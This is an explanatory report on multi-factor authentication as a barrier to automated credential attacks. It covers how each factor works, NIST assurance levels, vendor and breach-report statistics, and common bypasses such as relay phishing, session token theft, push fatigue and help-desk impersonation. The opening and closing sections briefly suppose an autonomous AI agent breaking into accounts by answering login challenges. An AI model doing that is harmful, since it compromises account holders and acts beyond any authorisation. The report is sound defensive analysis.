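# Multi-factor authentication as a barrier to automated credential-based intrusion

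## What a second login factor checks, and when

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires users to log in with at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. Banks, employers and email providers use it so that a leaked password alone is not enough to open an account. Many of the attacks it must stop are automated. Software can try stolen passwords on thousands of accounts unattended, and an autonomous agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person directing each one) could in principle do the same and also respond to further login prompts. How well MFA stops these attacks depends on what the second proof shows and when the service requires it.

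### From password to session token

In an ordinary webmail login, the user types a username and password, and the browser sends both over an encrypted connection. The service stores a salted hash instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a one-way function run on the password plus a random value. At login, the service runs the same function on the submitted password and compares the results. A match shows that the sender knows the password, but not who the sender is. Because the password is the same every time, a copy taken last year works as well as the original. For this reason, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the current login standard (SP 800-63B) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not count passwords as resistant to replay.

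The service then asks for the second factor: a code, an approval on a phone, or a security key. A correct response shows that the sender controls a particular device at about that time, or is in contact with someone who does. Most of the documented ways past MFA rely on such contact.

If both checks pass, the service issues a session token, a random value that the browser stores (usually as a cookie) and attaches to every later request. The service then checks only the token. A valid token shows only that the software sending the request holds a value the service issued after an earlier login. Temoshok and colleagues require at least 64 bits for this value, forbid services from exposing it to any intermediary, and limit how long it stays valid. For the middle of NIST's three assurance levels, they recommend a new login every 24 hours and a timeout after an hour of inactivity. If only the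 inactivity limit has passed, a password or a fingerprint is enough to resume. A service that follows the guideline may therefore ask for the phone only once a day.

Apps often hold an access token, which lets them act on the user's behalf. The token can stay valid long after the user has left, so NIST tells services not to treat it as a sign that the user is present.

### Attacks that need only a password

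In credential stuffing, software takes username and password pairs leaked from one service and tries them at others, where some users will have reused the same password. Password spraying doesn't require a leak, because the software tries a few very common passwords on a large number of accounts.

Defences that work on the password itself give limited protection against these attacks. NIST requires a service to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account, but an attacker who tries five common passwords on each of 100,000 accounts can make half a million guesses without causing more than five failures on any account. A blocklist helps more, and NIST requires services to refuse any new password that appears in a list of common or previously leaked ones. Length does little against stuffing, because a leaked password works however long it is. NIST requires at least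 15 characters when the password is used alone and at least eight when it is used with a second factor.

Attackers try leaked passwords on accounts with MFA. *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examined 128,000 Microsoft business accounts whose passwords had leaked between April and September 2022. It found 7,861 with MFA that attackers had demonstrably tried to get into using the password. These attackers had already passed the password check, so getting in depended on the second factor, which a small share got past.

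### Codes and push prompts

To check a login by text message, the service generates a random code of at least six digits, sends it to the phone number on file, and waits for the user to type it into the login page. Under NIST's rules, the code works once and expires within ten minutes. A correct code shows that somebody can read messages sent to that number, but not that they hold the phone, because the phone company decides where the messages go.

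App codes remove the phone company. When the user enrols, the service and the app agree on a secret key, K, and afterwards each computes the same one-time code independently. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, published as RFC 6238, give the method:

T = floor((current Unix time − T0) / X)

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

Unix time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970. T0 is the moment the count begins, normally zero, and X is the length of a time step, normally 30 seconds, so T is the number of whole steps since T0. With these values, T changes from 1 to 2 at 60 seconds. HMAC-SHA-1, a keyed hash function, mixes K and T into a long string that nobody can feasibly predict without K. Truncate reduces this string to a number short enough to type, usually six digits. The service does the same calculation with its own copy of K and compares the results.

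Because clocks and networks lag, M'Raihi and colleagues recommend accepting a code from at most one time step back, which keeps a code valid for up to a minute. The service must also refuse a code that it has already accepted. Neither rule helps if a third party sees an unused code and uses it first while it is still valid, a risk that M'Raihi and colleagues acknowledge. Blind guessing is a much smaller risk. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which is how NIST arrived at its cap of 100.

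A push prompt requires less of the user. The service sends a request to an app on the phone, and the user taps approve or deny. In the simplest form, the reply contains only that choice and nothing links it to the screen where the login began, so a user can approve a login that a stranger started. Number matching adds a link by showing a number on the login screen that the user has to type into the phone. Temoshok and colleagues now require a transfer of this kind and no longer accept prompts that only ask for approval, because users had approved unwanted requests to make them stop. They also reject designs in which the user picks the right number from a short list, since the user can guess.

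### How a passkey binds to a site

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a device creates for one site. The device keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and the site stores the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Unlike the methods described so far, a passkey login doesn't end with a person reading something and typing or tapping it somewhere. *Web Authentication* (2026), known as WebAuthn, sets the rules for passkeys. It is a specification from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards.

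1. The service sends the browser a challenge, a fresh random value.
2. The browser puts the challenge into a small record, the client data, together with the origin of the page that made the request (its web address up to the domain name). Mozilla's reference page *AuthenticatorResponse* shows both fields. The browser then hashes the record.
3. The browser passes the hash and the site's identifier, a domain name such as example.com, to the authenticator, which is the device or program that holds the keys. The authenticator discards every key that belongs to a different identifier. If none remains, it returns an error and signs nothing.
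4. The user consents, with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint, and the authenticator signs.
5. The service checks the signature with its stored public key, and compares the signed contents with what it expected.

In symbols, the authenticator computes

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

where ‖ means "joined end to end", SHA-256 is a hash function, and the authenticator data begins with SHA-256(site identifier). One signature therefore covers both the site and the challenge.

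Suppose a user opens a convincing copy of their bank's login page at a slightly different address. The browser uses the address it loaded, so the authenticator looks for a key for the wrong domain and finds none. Even if it produced a signature, the signed data would contain the false site's address and the bank would reject it. Replaying a recording of an earlier login also fails, because the challenge has changed. The user does not have to notice anything. Temoshok and colleagues define phishing resistance in these terms, as a protocol's ability to keep valid answers from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

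A passkey is normally tied to one domain, but a company with several domains can publish a list of them at the domain the passkey is tied to, and browsers that support the feature will let the listed sites use it. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* describes this arrangement, which suits retailers with a separate domain in each country. Outsiders cannot add a site to the list unless they control the original site.

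Smart cards achieve the same result by signing data unique to the encrypted connection, so the signature is useless on any other connection. NIST considers this method slightly stronger because it works even against an impostor who has obtained a certificate in the real site's name.

In the W3C specification, once the server has checked a passkey's signature, it does whatever it would otherwise do after a login, such as setting cookies. Even a passkey, the strongest login available, can therefore end in an ordinary session token.

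### The official ranking

NIST sets three authentication assurance levels, rather than ranking methods in a single list, and states which methods can reach each level. Level 1 accepts a password alone, level 2 requires two factors, and level 3 also requires that one of the two be a phishing-resistant key that cannot leave its hardware. The table applies these rules, from Temoshok and colleagues, to the methods above.

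| Method | What a correct answer shows | Phishing-resistant | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password alone | The sender knows the password | No | 1 |
| Password and text-message code | Somebody can read messages sent to the user's number | No | 2, restricted |
| Password and app code | Somebody can read the app's current code | No | 2 |
| Password and simple push prompt | Somebody tapped approve | No | Not accepted |
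| Password and push prompt with number matching | Somebody with the phone knew the number on the login screen | No | 2 |
| Synced passkey, unlocked with a PIN or fingerprint | The holder of the key signed for this site | Yes | 2 |
| Security key or smart card, with a PIN | The holder of this piece of hardware signed for this site | Yes | 3 |

"Restricted" means that a service may still use text messages but must offer an alternative, warn users of the risk, and plan for when NIST withdraws the method. Codes sent by email do not qualify as a second factor, partly because a password alone may open the mailbox. A fingerprint or face counts only when combined with a physical device, because neither is a secret. Synced passkeys stop at level 2 because somebody might copy a key that can move between devices.

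The most important distinction among level 2 methods is whether they resist phishing. Any method that has the user enter a code by hand does not, because nothing ties the code to the session the user meant it for. NIST requires every level 2 service to offer a phishing-resistant option, but lets members of the public decline it. Federal agencies must require their own staff and contractors to use it.

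### When the service asks

Services normally check a second factor when a session starts and rely on the session token after that, because asking on every click would drive users to workarounds. Many skip the check even at the start of some sessions. Meyer and colleagues describe how Microsoft, Google and Okta, a company that runs logins for other firms, moved to risk-based challenges over the past decade. The provider looks at passive signals such as the location and reputation of the internet address, the reputation of the device, and the time between login attempts. It demands further proof if the pattern looks irregular or if somebody asks to change the password.

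Figures on how many websites use MFA and risk-based checks are a few years old. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2024) cites a 2023 survey of 208 popular websites, in which about 42% offered MFA and about 22% used risk-based checks.

Risk-based challenges save users a lot of typing, but if the scoring misclassifies a hostile login as normal, the password is the only check left. NIST allows such risk signals as an additional check, but not as a substitute for a factor or a way to raise a login's assurance level. An account with MFA switched on may therefore require only a password on most days.

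### Where the barrier can fail

An intruder can get past a second factor without breaking any of the cryptography above. The user may approve a login that somebody else began, which is the weakness of the simple push prompt. A code may also reach the wrong party, either because the phone company texts it to the wrong phone or because the user types it into a fake page that passes it on to the real service (relay phishing).

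Enrolment is less secure than it looks. People lose phones, so every service needs a way to register a new second factor, and anyone who gets through that process controls the account from then on. Temoshok and colleagues call recovery the weak point of many login systems and attribute this partly to cost, since call centres are expensive and the cheaper substitutes are often less secure. Under Büttner and Gruschka's scoring rule, a login that requires several proofs together is as strong as the strongest of them, but one that accepts any of several routes is only as strong as the weakest. An account protected by a password plus a security key therefore scores high, but its score drops to low if it also allows recovery through an email address, which they score low.

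A thief who copies the issued token from the user's computer can use it without logging in. The service's own software can also have errors. For instance, NIST specifies that sending a new login code must not reset the count of failed attempts. A service that does reset it allows far more guesses at a six-digit code than the limit was meant to permit.

Some accounts have no second factor, either because the user never enrolled or because the site does not offer MFA, as was the case for most sites in the 2023 survey. Machine credentials, the keys and tokens that software uses to log in, also lack one because no person is present to type a code or touch a security key.

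## How much MFA reduces account compromise

Most of the evidence on how well MFA works comes from the companies that run large login services, because they hold the logs. Microsoft has for years given a figure of about 99%, sometimes 99.9%, but has not always meant the same thing by it. The most careful version of the figure comes from a study by Meyer and colleagues, whose main result covers a far larger population than their sample of leaked passwords, discussed earlier.

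### Microsoft's estimate for 2022

Meyer and colleagues studied accounts in Azure Active Directory (now Entra ID), the Microsoft service through which companies, universities and governments log in their staff. They started with accounts that showed suspicious activity between April 22 and September 22, 2022. If such an account had MFA, the service automatically asked for the second factor. Specialists later reviewed the logs of a sample of these sessions to determine whether an intruder had got in. They confirmed 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without.

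Those counts miss most of the problem. Many victims just change their password and tell nobody, and Microsoft cannot review billions of accounts by hand. To estimate the total, Meyer and colleagues borrowed the benchmark-multiplier method from epidemiologists, who use it to count people who rarely report themselves, such as drug users. It needs a complete count of cases in one part of the population, called the benchmark, and a random sample that shows what share of all cases the benchmark covers:

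N = B / π

B is the number of cases in the benchmark, π is the share of all cases that it covers, and N is the estimated total. If a clinic's register lists 200 drug users and a survey suggests that one user in ten is on the register, the estimate is 2,000. Because π is itself uncertain, the simple quotient tends to come out slightly too high, so the study subtracts a correction, where n is the size of the random sample:

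N = B / π − (1/n) × B × (1 − π) / π

Meyer and colleagues ran this calculation 1,000 times for each group, drawing a value of π from its range of plausible values each time, and reported the median.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises confirmed by reviewers (B) | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Share of compromises covered (π), 95% interval | 2.20% to 3.01% | 0.18% to 0.26% |
| Estimated compromises (N) | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
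| Share of accounts compromised | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk follows from the last row, by the formula that medical researchers use for vaccines:

risk reduction = 1 − (risk with MFA / risk without MFA) = 1 − (0.0079 / 1.0071) = 99.22%

Over the five months, intruders got into about 10,000 of every million accounts without MFA and 79 of every million with it. Meyer and colleagues also report that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most accounts come to no harm in any five months. By the same estimates, almost 99% of the accounts without MFA stayed secure too.

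### How much weight the estimate can bear

Random sampling error has little effect on this estimate. Even if the true value of π lay at the unfavourable end of both intervals, the reduction would still be about 98.9%.

The gap between the two values of π matters more. Reviewers confirmed ten times as many compromises without MFA as with it, but the estimated totals differ by a factor of 119 because the study estimates that the review covered about one compromise in 39 among accounts with MFA and only one in 466 among the others. With equal coverage, the same counts would give a risk reduction of about 91%. Coverage may have differed, perhaps because a failed challenge gives reviewers more evidence, but Meyer and colleagues do not explain the gap. They also do not give the size of the random samples or say how they identified compromised accounts in them.

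The starting point could also hide compromises. An intruder who gets past MFA with a stolen session token may look much like the real user and never trigger a review. Most of these missing compromises would belong in the MFA column, so leaving them out would make MFA look more effective than it is.

The study is also observational, so it did not assign MFA to accounts at random. As Meyer and colleagues explain, the organisation that provides an account decides whether to require MFA, and one that does probably takes other precautions as well. Those precautions could make MFA look more effective than it is. MFA could also look less effective than it is if administrators protect their most valuable accounts first and attackers try hardest to get into those.

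Older mail protocols such as SMTP, IMAP and POP accept a username and password and do not support a second factor. According to WeLiveSecurity (2020), Microsoft reported at the RSA security conference in early 2020 that 99.7% of password spraying and 97% of attempts with leaked passwords went through these protocols. The chance of compromise rose to 7.2% for accounts with SMTP enabled, compared with about 0.5% a month for all business accounts. Sophos (2020) adds that the accounts without MFA tended to use the old protocols and to belong to people who reused passwords.

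Disabling the old protocols cut the likelihood of compromise by 67%, according to The Register's *Enable that MF-ing MFA* (2020). Microsoft's "security defaults" setting enforced MFA and disabled the old protocols together. An organisation that used it would have counted in the statistics as an MFA customer, though part of its improvement came from disabling the protocols.

Accounts with and without MFA differ in compromise risk by a factor of about 127, but old protocols could explain part of that difference. As a rough calculation, suppose that in 2022 every account with MFA had these protocols off and every account without MFA had them on. The protocols would then explain a factor of three, leaving a factor of 42 for MFA, or a 97.6% reduction in risk. The real overlap between MFA use and disabled protocols was surely less complete.

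The study's totals fit only loosely with Microsoft's figures for MFA adoption before and after 2022. Dividing the estimated compromises by the compromise rates gives about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without, or 52% adoption. The Register reports a rate of about 11% in early 2020, and Meyer and colleagues say that adoption rose by more than 400% between 2019 and 2022, which from a base of 11% would mean over 55%. But ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* gives 41% from Microsoft's 2024 report. A fall from 52% would mean that about a tenth of all accounts dropped MFA in two years, which is unlikely.

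The implied total number of accounts also differs oddly between years. Intruders got into 1.2 million accounts in January 2020, or 0.5% of the total. That implies about 240 million accounts, a sixth of the number implied for 2022. Microsoft most likely counted different things each time, such as accounts active in one month and accounts active over a longer period.

The estimated reduction does not depend much on the share of accounts that had MFA. If only 41% of the 1.45 billion accounts had it and the compromise estimates stayed the same, the reduction would be 98.8%. With 25%, it would be 97.5%.

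Finally, Microsoft sells the product, its employees wrote the study, and its specialists judged the cases. This is not evidence of bad faith, but outsiders cannot repeat the count because they do not have the logs. Comparable independent measurements are hard to find for the same reason.

Even the largest single correction above, which assumes equal coverage, leaves a tenfold reduction in risk, so MFA seems to have prevented the great majority of compromises in this population. The digits after the decimal point are much less reliable.

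### When the attacker already has the password

The estimate for the whole population mixes accounts under attack with accounts that nobody tried to enter. The sample of leaked passwords avoids this problem because it includes 7,861 MFA-protected accounts where attackers had entered the correct password. Meyer and colleagues examined the 30 days before Microsoft discovered each leak and found that MFA had kept the attacker out of 98.56% of these accounts.

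| Second factor | Accounts the attacker entered |
|---|---|
| Code from Microsoft's Authenticator app | 0.99% |
| Push prompt from the same app | 0.97% |
| Code by text message | 1.66% |
| All | 1.44% |

A failure rate of 1.44% means about 113 accounts. That rate is about 180 times the compromise rate for MFA accounts in general, although the two rates cover periods of different length. An organisation that knows its passwords have leaked should plan for the higher rate.

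From these rates, Meyer and colleagues conclude that text messages were "40.8% less effective" than the app. The phrase suggests that text messages stopped little more than half as many attacks, which is wrong. The 40.8% compares failures:

(1.66 − 0.98) / 1.66 ≈ 41%

The app kept attackers out of 99.02% of accounts and text messages kept them out of 98.34%, a gap of less than one percentage point. But the app failed about 41% less often than text messages did. The difference in failures is more useful to a company choosing between the two methods for 100,000 staff, while the success rates are more useful to someone deciding whether a text-message code is better than nothing.

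The app's rate also rests on few cases. The overall rate of 1.44% implies that about two thirds of the attacked accounts used text messages, which leaves roughly 2,500 that used the app, with about 25 failures. A few more or fewer failures would change the ratio noticeably.

A bigger problem is that the sample has no comparison group. In their summary, Meyer and colleagues describe the 98.56%, like the 99.22%, as a reduction in risk. But calculating that reduction also requires the share of accounts without MFA that were compromised when an attacker had the right password, which the study does not report. The reduction is 98.56% only if all of those accounts were compromised. That is close to what one would expect, but not certain, because Microsoft also blocks some logins for other reasons, such as a suspicious internet address. If only half of the accounts without MFA had been compromised,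 the reduction would be 1 − (1.44 / 50), or about 97%.

### Where the 99.9% figure came from

Many security guides still give a higher number, 99.9%. It became popular in August 2019, when Microsoft's *One simple action you can take to prevent 99.9 percent of attacks* (2019) stated that MFA "can block over 99.9 percent of account compromise attacks". The post offers no supporting data. Alex Weinert, who worked on identity security at Microsoft and later co-wrote the 2022 study, worded the claim differently. Slashdot's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication Blocks 99.9% of Account Hacks, Microsoft Says* quotes him as saying that, "based on our studies", an account with MFA is more than 99.9% less likely to be compromised.

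Weinert gave more detail at the RSA conference in 2020, where he used the figure in yet another sense. The Register reported him as saying that if an account had been compromised, there was a 99.9% chance that it did not have MFA. How much protection this implies depends on how many accounts had MFA. Only 11% did, so even if MFA had been useless, 89% of the compromised accounts would have lacked it.

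The adoption rate makes it possible to work out the protection. Among compromised accounts 0.1% had MFA, against 11% of all accounts. For accounts without MFA the two shares are 99.9% and 89%. Dividing each group's share of the compromises by its share of the accounts gives its relative risk:

(0.001 / 0.11) / (0.999 / 0.89) ≈ 0.0081

An account with MFA therefore had about 0.8% of the risk of one without, a reduction of 99.2%. Because the 99.9% in the conference figures is rounded, the reduction could be anywhere from 98.8% to 99.6%. This agrees well with the 99.22% for 2022, though both results come from the same company and have the same possible biases. The conference figures do not support Weinert's earlier statement, because they leave about eight times as much risk as a 99.9% reduction would.

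Meyer and colleagues repeated the older calculation on their 2022 data and found that 99.17% of compromised accounts lacked MFA, down from 99.9%. Rising adoption explains the drop, because as more people use MFA, a larger share of victims will have it, even if it works as well as before. If the relative risk stays at 0.0081 and adoption rises from 11% to 52%, the expected share of compromised accounts without MFA is 99.1%.

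### Google's results by type of attacker

Microsoft's totals do not separate crude attacks from skilled ones. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko et al., 2019) distinguishes between them, using logins to Google accounts from February to May 2018. Five of its seven authors worked at Google and two at New York University. It covers risk-based login challenges, which Google uses even on accounts whose owners never switched on MFA. MFA uses many of the same checks, such as a code by text message or a prompt on the phone. Other challenges only ask for information, such as the user's secondary email address.

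They assembled attacks of three kinds:

- 300,000 challenges to bots, which try leaked or guessed passwords in bulk. Google's reCAPTCHA system had flagged these logins as automated.
- 50,867 challenges to phishers. The researchers began with 400,000 accounts whose valid passwords had been stolen, and grouped the later logins to find intruders who were working through several accounts. Only about a fifth of the 400,000 had any new login at all.
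- 453 challenges to targeted attackers, who had gone after 214 particular accounts.

Doerfler and colleagues found that text-message codes and phone prompts both blocked 100% of bots. Text-message codes blocked 96% of phishers and 76% of targeted attackers, while prompts blocked 99% and 90%. Questions that test only knowledge stopped 73% of bots and as few as 10% of phishers, who often collect the answers along with the password. For users at high risk, Doerfler and colleagues recommended security keys. Meyer and colleagues cite this study but attribute the series 100%, 96% and 76% to challenges and MFA in general, when it is the series for text-message codes.

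The 100% block rate against bots may overstate how well the challenges work. Doerfler and colleagues recorded whether each attacker passed the challenge, failed it, asked for a different one or gave up, and they warn that some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked. A bot that leaves when the challenge appears counts as blocked even though it never tried to get past, so the researchers think they probably underestimated what bots can do. They add that the sample favours bots that reCAPTCHA can recognise. The result is good evidence about the bots of 2018, but almost no evidence about software that reads the challenge and tries to answer it.

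The targeted attackers clearly did try, but the result for them rests on a small sample of 453 challenges on 214 accounts, and the researchers did not know what technique was used against many of the accounts. Still, the drop from 100% to 76% for the same text-message code is too large to put down to chance, and only the attackers' effort differed between the rows.

### What attackers mostly do

The more common a type of attacker is, the more it affects an average block rate. The *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* (Microsoft, 2025) breaks down the attacks on logins and accounts that Microsoft's security products flagged between April and June 2025.

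| Type of attack | Share |
|---|---|
| Password spraying and other password guessing | More than 97% |
| Theft of session tokens by malware | 2.4042% |
| Relay phishing | 0.2375% |
| Attacks on login infrastructure | 0.1692% |
| Attacks on MFA itself | 0.0033% |
| Consent phishing (tricking a user into granting a malicious app access) | 0.0005% |

These are shares of alerts, not break-ins. Guessing takes almost no effort per attempt and nearly always fails. A relay phishing site takes more work, but it captures a session that has already passed MFA. An attack type that makes up a quarter of a percent of alerts could therefore make up a much larger share of compromises, though the breakdown doesn't show how much larger. Direct attacks on MFA account for about one alert in 30,000, perhaps because attackers have easier options.

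Microsoft analyzed a password-spraying campaign against 12.2 million accounts and found that few login attempts reached the second factor. In 45% of attempts, the username was valid but the password was wrong. In only 1.5%, the attacker had the right password and encountered MFA. Microsoft takes the low figure as a sign that few of these accounts had MFA, which is probably part of the explanation. Password guessing would also produce a low figure, because an attacker who gets the password wrong never reaches the second factor.

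The meaning of a block rate therefore depends on which attempts it counts. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft states that MFA blocks over 99% of "unauthorized access attempts". If that includes wrong guesses, the password alone would have stopped most of them. A fair test of MFA would count only attempts with the right password, as in the leaked-password sample.

Microsoft also uses the 99% figure for more than one kind of MFA. *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, Microsoft's blog post on the report, says that phishing-resistant MFA can stop over 99% of bulk password attacks, even when the attacker has the right password. The report gives the same figure for "modern" MFA and for MFA in general, so it can't be used to work out how much better a passkey is than a text message. The two may be almost equally effective against password guessing, because either one stops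 an attacker who has only the password. Passkeys work better against relay phishing, but it is too rare in these alerts to affect the average much.

In a new edition published in October 2026, Microsoft (2026) counts about 31 million identity risk detections a day for the year to June 2026, down from 38 million the year before. The drop could reflect fewer attacks or a change in what the systems flag. Microsoft still lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards.

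### Block rates and attackers who adapt

An overall block rate is a weighted average. If each type of attack makes up a share s of the total and MFA blocks a proportion b of that type, then

overall block rate = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + s₃b₃ + …

Averaging across attack types can hide how often targeted attacks succeed. If every challenge in Google's study had been a text-message code, the codes would have stopped all 300,000 bot attempts, 96% of the 50,867 phishing attempts and 76% of the 453 targeted attempts, or 99.4% overall. A company could truthfully advertise that figure even though about one in four targeted attempts succeeded. Doubling the bot traffic would also raise the figure without making accounts any safer.

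A rate per account also understates the risk to an organisation, because an intruder may need to compromise only one account. If an attacker has working passwords for 50 employees, all with MFA, and each account independently has the 1.44% chance of compromise found in the leaked-password sample, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9856⁵⁰, or about 52%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because accounts at one company share the same settings and support desk and so are not fully independent.

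Attackers were already adapting when Google collected its data. Doerfler and colleagues note that phishers gathered victims' phone numbers and internet addresses as well as passwords to get through the challenges. Grzegorz Milka, an engineer who worked on account takeover at Google, presented evidence at a USENIX conference that attackers had also begun to collect users' answers to challenges and the data used in risk scoring. Microsoft reported in 2025 that as more organisations adopt phishing-resistant MFA, attackers steal session tokens, imitate the user's location, trick users into handing over one-time codes, or target the accounts that software uses, which often have wide permissions and weak controls.

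A vendor's block rate comes to overstate MFA's protection over time, because it describes the attacks that were common when the data was collected, and MFA gives attackers a reason to stop using them. The 99% figures are still a good reason to turn on MFA, since bulk password guessing continues and accounts without MFA are fully exposed to it. But the figures are a poor guide to how well MFA will stop an attacker who sees the request for a second factor and looks for another way in.

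An autonomous agent could be such an attacker, and the existing averages include very few of them. In a summary of the 2026 report, Microsoft (2026) says that the volume of AI-run attacks remains low and that people still meaningfully direct most complex intrusions. At that volume, the overall block rate would barely change even if such agents got past MFA every time.

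## What breach investigations say about accounts that had MFA

Login services record every attempt on their accounts, including the millions that fail. Incident responders, the specialists organisations hire after a break-in, mostly see intrusions that worked. Their reports therefore include many of the skilled attackers who barely affect an average block rate. But the reports describe only organisations that discovered a breach and called for help, so they can't show how often MFA works.

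Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber risk specialist, explains this limit of breach data in an appendix to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. An attack appears in the data only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, and the record met Verizon's quality rules and reached one of its contributors. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches, but Martin-Vegue warns readers not to take this as a 48% chance of being hit. Similarly, the share of victims whose MFA failed does not measure how likely MFA is to fail.

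### How intruders got in during 2025

*M-Trends 2026* covers targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating in 2025. Its percentages are based only on investigations in which Mandiant could tell how the intruder first got in. Verizon pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, insurers and police forces. It counts an event as a breach only if somebody confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Its figures on how intruders got in cover 20,023 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, and exclude employees' mistakes and misuse of access.

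| First way in | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit of a software flaw | 32% | 6% | 31% |
| Voice phishing (Verizon: pretexting) | 11% | 23% | 6% |
| Earlier intrusion by another group | 10% | | |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% | 13% |
| Compromised or malicious website | 8% | | |
| Email phishing (Verizon: all phishing) | 6% | 15% | 16% |
| Insider | 6% | 14% | Left out |
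| Supplier or other third party | 5% | 17% | Counted separately |
| Other | 13% | 9% | |

Mandiant's and Verizon's categories match only roughly. Mandiant's voice phishing involves a live person who steers the conversation. Verizon's pretexting also requires a two-way exchange built on a false story, but it can take place by email or text message. Verizon's phishing is a message sent through any channel in the hope of a click.

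MFA would seldom have stopped the largest groups of intrusions in Mandiant's full sample. Exploits, earlier intrusions, malicious websites and insiders together make up 56% of cases. Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers the victims had hired, and an employee with a valid account can normally pass MFA.

That 56% is still an imperfect count of intrusions in which MFA played no part. Some exploits give attackers session tokens that let them bypass MFA, as a Citrix NetScaler flaw did in July 2025. The category for earlier intrusions also doesn't show how the first group got in, which could have been through a login. This matters most for ransomware, where *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a blog post by the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, puts earlier intrusions at 30% of cases.

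Mandiant defines cloud cases as intrusions into the victim's own cloud environment, such as its hosted email, files or servers. Much of this sits behind a login page that anyone on the internet can reach, so an attacker with a working login doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. Phishing by phone or email and stolen credentials account for 54% of cloud cases, compared with 26% of all cases. Exploits account for 6% of cloud cases, compared with 32% of all cases.

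In the cloud, attackers mostly target people and logins, where MFA is supposed to help. Voice phishing is their most common method, partly because a caller can defeat MFA without attacking the technology. Mandiant describes one group that called help desks, posed as employees, and asked for password resets and changes to MFA settings. Another group persuaded users to approve a malicious version of a legitimate app.

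### Did stolen credentials decline?

The share of intrusions that Mandiant attributed to stolen credentials fell from 16% in 2024 to 9% in 2025. Verizon's figure fell from 22% to 13% between the last two editions of its report. Changes in counting explain part of the drop, and MFA may also have contributed.

Verizon began to track pretexting as a separate way in, though it often overlaps with the use of stolen credentials. Without this change, the share for credentials would have been 16%, so reclassification accounts for a third of the nine-point fall. Verizon also collected far more data in bulk from large public extortion campaigns and ransomware groups. If those campaigns relied mainly on software flaws, the share for credentials would fall even if the number of stolen logins stayed the same.

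Mandiant's stolen-credentials category typically covers cases where the first sign of an intrusion is a login with a valid password, which may have come from malware, a leak or a public code repository. The category does not separate accounts that lacked a second factor from accounts where the intruder got past one.

Credentials also matter after the initial entry. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with it. An intruder who enters through a software flaw often needs somebody's login to go further, so MFA on internal systems can still limit the damage.

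### Absent, misconfigured or bypassed

An organisation can truthfully say that it had MFA even if one of its logins did not require it. Martin-Vegue gives the example of a hospital that uses MFA for email and medical records but not for its VPN, which staff use to connect from outside. If an intruder enters through the VPN with a stolen password, MFA has not failed, because the VPN did not require it.

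In one of Verizon's datasets, 37% of organisations had an administrator account with MFA disabled on a cloud infrastructure service. The share was 14% for Snowflake, a data-storage service whose customers had suffered a wave of attacks through stolen accounts. Verizon thinks most customers learned from those attacks. Both figures cover organisations that were checked whether or not they had been breached, so they measure exposure rather than the causes of breaches.

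Another Verizon dataset counts missing and badly configured MFA together, with 7,513 cases in the cloud accounts of suppliers and other third parties. Half were fixed within about a month, but roughly 32% stayed open, and only 23% of the organisations fixed all of theirs. Fixing half of the weak password and excessive permission findings took much longer, almost eight months. Verizon traces a good number of the publicised cloud incidents involving third parties in 2025 to insecure authentication, including absent MFA, or to excessive permissions, but gives no percentage for absent MFA alone.

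Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, found MFA weaknesses in 35% of the cases it handled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026). In some of these cases, intruders registered a new device to an account they had already compromised, which can let them answer later MFA requests themselves.

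One first-quarter case was closer to a misconfiguration. The intruder set up Outlook to connect directly to the victim's Exchange mail server. As with the old mail protocols, this connection bypassed MFA, in this case Duo, which protected the ordinary login. The intruder didn't have to steal a code or trick a user into approving a prompt.

For the second quarter, Cisco Talos (2026) reported "authentication abuse" in 65% of cases, up from 35%. The 35% matches the earlier figure for MFA weaknesses, so "authentication abuse" is apparently a new name for the same measure. Attackers frequently got past MFA through relay phishing, session token theft, push fatigue and registration of their own devices. But authentication abuse is a wider category than bypassed MFA, so the 65% does not show what share of victims had their second factor fail, let alone how often MFA fails.

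DomainTools (2025), citing Verizon's 2025 report, says that push fatigue featured in 14% of social engineering incidents, which are attacks that work by deceiving people. Social engineering made up 17% of all breaches in Verizon's report. If push fatigue was equally common in the social engineering incidents that were confirmed breaches, it played a part in about 2.4% of all breaches (0.14 × 0.17).

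Quarterly figures also vary widely. In the third quarter of 2025, exploits of internet-facing applications appeared in over 60% of Talos's cases, up from under 10% the quarter before. Cisco Talos (2025) attributes the jump largely to ToolShell, a chain of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software. By the second quarter of 2026, phishing was the main way in, accounting for over half of cases. MFA cannot have become irrelevant and then crucial again within a year; the figures moved because one campaign changed the mix of attacks.

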